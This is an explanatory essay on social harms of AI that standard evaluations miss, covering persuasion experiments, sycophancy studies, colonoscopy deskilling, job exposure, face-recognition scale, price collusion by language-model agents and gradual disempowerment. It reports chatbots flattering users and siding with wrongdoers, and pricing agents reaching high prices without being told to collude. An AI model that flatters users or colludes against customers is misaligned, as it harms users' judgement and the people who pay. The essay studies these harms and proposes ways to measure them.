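*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective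 as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. A fraudulent charity could use the same skill.

Both sets of experiments used text conversations with recruited participants. In the 2025 work, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so participants were not just being polite. It is much less clear how many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot.

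### Advice that users like too much

Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, can harm the same person it pleases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

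In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a disapproving chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of the harm therefore falls on the other person in the conflict, who never used the chatbot.

Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on user ratings would have concluded that the flattering version was better and might have trained the next model to flatter more.

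The size of the effect depends on the comparison. In the study's preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report instructing the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared flattery with criticism and cannot separate their effects. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

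Two of the same researchers helped run a follow-up that included a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. At the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They had also become nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no worse.

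These effects are small. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a test with 1,099 people, in which one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier study came from the criticism in the comparison group, though the two results don't directly conflict, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

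Giving users a choice would not solve the problem. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. They may be right about what they need on a bad evening. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the lower satisfaction with other people fades or grows over years of use.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

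A tool can also improve its user's work while weakening the user's own skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

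| Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

A hospital that tested the tool only after installing it would compare the last two rows and find a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But the rate with AI is 3.1 points lower than the doctors' rate before the tool was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way if their doctors were already used to it. An error metric for the software would not detect the problem, because the software can work equally well even if the doctors get worse at working without it.

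The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't establish that AI caused it, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have missed more. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

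*Augmentation or erosion?* searched the research on clinical reasoning and found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

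| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it. However, the doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Some of their inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, too few to detect a modest change.

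A loss of unaided skill may not matter much if the aid is always there. In a published reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the machine does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomised trials consistently show higher detection with AI, particularly of very small polyps, though no long-term study has yet shown fewer deaths from cancer.

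### Tasks and jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark that tests models on paid work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work. The best models at the time were approaching these experts in work quality, and scores were rising roughly linearly.

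For a developer, a higher score is progress. For an accountant whose tasks are in the benchmark, it also measures exposure, meaning how much of the job a machine could do. Each error that a developer removes makes the model more useful to the accountant and a better substitute for her. The score can't tell her which effect will be larger, because that depends on how much more of the work customers want once it is cheaper:

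hours of human work = amount of work customers buy × human hours needed for each piece

Suppose AI halves the hours needed for a tax return. If customers then buy 30% more returns, total hours fall by 35% (1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65). If they buy three times as many, total hours rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Customers gain from cheaper returns in both cases, but in the first, some accountants lose their jobs or new graduates never get one.

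The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations, but it saw no clear fall in the total number of people employed. Head Topics reported in November that Statistics Canada had found youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes. Larger effects could still appear later, since employers can take years to reorganise around a new tool.

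### Face recognition without the mistakes

The best-known objection to police face recognition is that it makes mistakes, and makes more with some groups than others. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested commercial algorithms for NIST and found that many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two different Asian or African American faces as two white ones. The consequences of such errors include the wrongful arrests in the incident database that Hoffmann studied.

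Closing the gap in error rates between groups would spare innocent people from arrest. It would also remove the objection that has most restrained the technology, and police might then use it far more. Suppose a force makes 1,000 searches a year and 2% name the wrong person. After an upgrade, the error rate falls to 0.2% for all groups, and the force makes 50,000 searches a year. The number of searches that name the wrong person rises from 20 to 100 a year.

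before: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 wrong names and 980 right ones

after: 50,000 × 0.002 = 100 wrong names and 49,900 right ones

The error rate has fallen by 90%, but five times as many people are wrongly named. The false match rate is the same whether the police are looking for missing children or listing everyone who attended a lawful protest. In the first case, the 49,900 correct names are an enormous benefit. In the second, they cause most of the harm, and people may stay away from the next protest.

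The argument depends on the prediction that better accuracy leads to wider use. That is plausible, but cost, public opinion and laws such as the EU's ban on most live face recognition also affect how much the police search. People who object to being watched should say so directly, because an objection based only on errors will no longer apply once the errors are fixed.

### High prices without an agreement

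A shopkeeper who hands pricing to an AI agent wants it to make money. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents in simulated markets and found that they reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents did their job, and the sellers gained at their customers' expense.

Economists have long known how this can happen without an agreement. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them £4, to 100 customers a day. If both charge £9, they share the customers and earn £250 each. A shop that undercuts by a penny takes all the customers and earns £499, but the other then starts a price war that wipes out both shops' profits. Let *d* be the value today of a pound earned tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worth

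250 + 250*d* + 250*d*² + … = 250 ÷ (1 − *d*)

which is more than £499 whenever *d* is above about 0.5. Any shop that cares much about next week will leave the price alone, provided it expects retaliation. Customers lose £5 on every item compared with a price equal to cost, though nobody has conspired.

Simpler learning programs can do the same. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews work in which pricing algorithms reached high prices without communicating, and other work in which language-model firms with a memory of past rounds divided up a market. It also notes that automated pricing is already widespread on platforms such as Amazon's marketplace. A simulation leaves out new competitors and customers who shop around, so we cannot use it to predict how much real prices will rise. Automated pricing can also lower prices when an agent matches a rival's discount.

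Testing one agent at a time would miss this harm, because the test would measure error as lost profit, and an agent that learned to avoid price wars would score very well. Evaluators would see the harm only if they put several capable agents in the same market and recorded what customers paid.

### Losing influence without a takeover

The largest claim of this kind is that people could lose control of their societies to AI systems that never disobey. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental progress could end in an existential catastrophe, as human influence over the economy, culture and the state wears away. The argument has roughly these steps:

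1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for most of what people contribute.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to use it, including those that would rather not.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
5. People who have lost economic weight also have less political power with which to reverse the change.

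*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. That makes responsibility hard to assign. Each company that replaces a department with AI may be acting sensibly and lawfully.

The argument depends mostly on its first and fourth steps. Pensioners keep their votes and savings after they stop working, and governments still listen to them. If whole populations lived like pensioners, with secure property and political rights, they might do very well. The reply is that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and nobody knows how secure those rights would be without those workers.

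The third step is also questionable, because it needs AI to keep advancing while society changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Mass unemployment might provoke strikes, new laws or a collapse in spending, any of which could slow the investment that progress depends on. But a slowdown in one country might not last if its rivals carried on.

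Concentration of power is a faster version of this harm. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that perfectly followed its operator's orders could do their work without refusing, which would remove that protection. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung made a similar point about aligned systems used by someone who wants control. Developers could train models to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and evaluators could test whether they do. This safeguard would help less against someone who gathered power through a series of lawful steps, or who controlled the training.

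There is no accepted test for either danger. Researchers could track the share of national income that goes to wages, or the share of official decisions that a person can still overturn. But wages' share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody has established what level of any such measure would be dangerous. Although the case for these claims currently rests on argument rather than measurement, they deserve attention because of what is at stake.

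### Are these matters for evaluation?

One objection is that these harms are a matter for politics. Tractors put farm workers out of work, but nobody considered this a safety failure. Voters should decide whether cheaper tax returns justify fewer accountants, and AI evaluators have no special authority on the question. A safety team that tried to assess every effect on society might also neglect dangers that only it can test for, such as AI systems helping people with weapons.

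The objection is right about who should decide, but it doesn't rule out measuring the effects. Drug trials record side effects even when a regulator or a patient must judge whether the benefit is worth them. An evaluator can report that a model moves opinions by 12 points without taking a view on whether campaigns should be allowed to use it.

Calling a harm an ordinary side effect of progress also assumes that we know how large it is. Societies have long used statistics, welfare payments and competition law to deal with unemployment and price-fixing. They have much less experience with an AI adviser that flatters hundreds of millions of people at once. The benefits of AI need measuring too, because a country that rejected every tool that causes some social harm would give up earlier cancer diagnoses and cheaper services.

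How much a developer should test for a harm depends on how much its own choices affect that harm. A model's flattery comes largely from training, so a single developer can measure and reduce it. Employment depends on thousands of employers, so it makes sense for developers to publish which tasks their models can do and what the models cost to use, and for statistical offices to track hiring and pay.

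### Before release and after it

| Possible harm | What a test before release can measure | What needs a trial or monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | How far a model moves volunteers, and how many of its claims are false | Whether people seek out such conversations, and whether votes change |
| Flattery | How often a model endorses conduct that most people condemn | What months of use do to friendships and judgement |
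| Loss of skill | How well doctors perform with the tool | How well they perform without it, before and after they get used to it |
| Lost jobs | Which tasks the model can do, and at what cost | Hiring, hours and pay in exposed occupations |
| Surveillance | False matches for each group | How many searches the police make, and of whom |
| High prices | Prices in simulated markets with several agents | Prices and profit margins where sellers adopt agents |
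| Loss of human influence | No accepted test | No accepted indicator |

Some of the tests in the middle column already exist. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of flattery before release, using measures like theirs. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that tests of single replies cannot assess harms that build up over repeated conversations, so an audit could compare models but not show how much damage each would do.

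Monitoring after release has its own difficulty, which is working out what would have happened without the AI. The simplest remedy is a comparison group:

effect of AI = change where people adopted it − change where they did not

Suppose detection without AI falls from 28% to 22% at hospitals that bought the tool, and from 28% to 25% at similar hospitals that did not. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 3 percentage points, and the other 3 points have some other cause, such as a heavier workload. The Polish study had no comparison hospitals without the tool. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off, which would supply the half of the data that comes from hospitals with the tool.

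For a chatbot that anyone can use, there may be no comparable group of non-users. A developer can create a comparison group by giving randomly chosen volunteers a less flattering version for several months. The developer would then have to ask both groups about their friends and families, as well as how much they liked the product.
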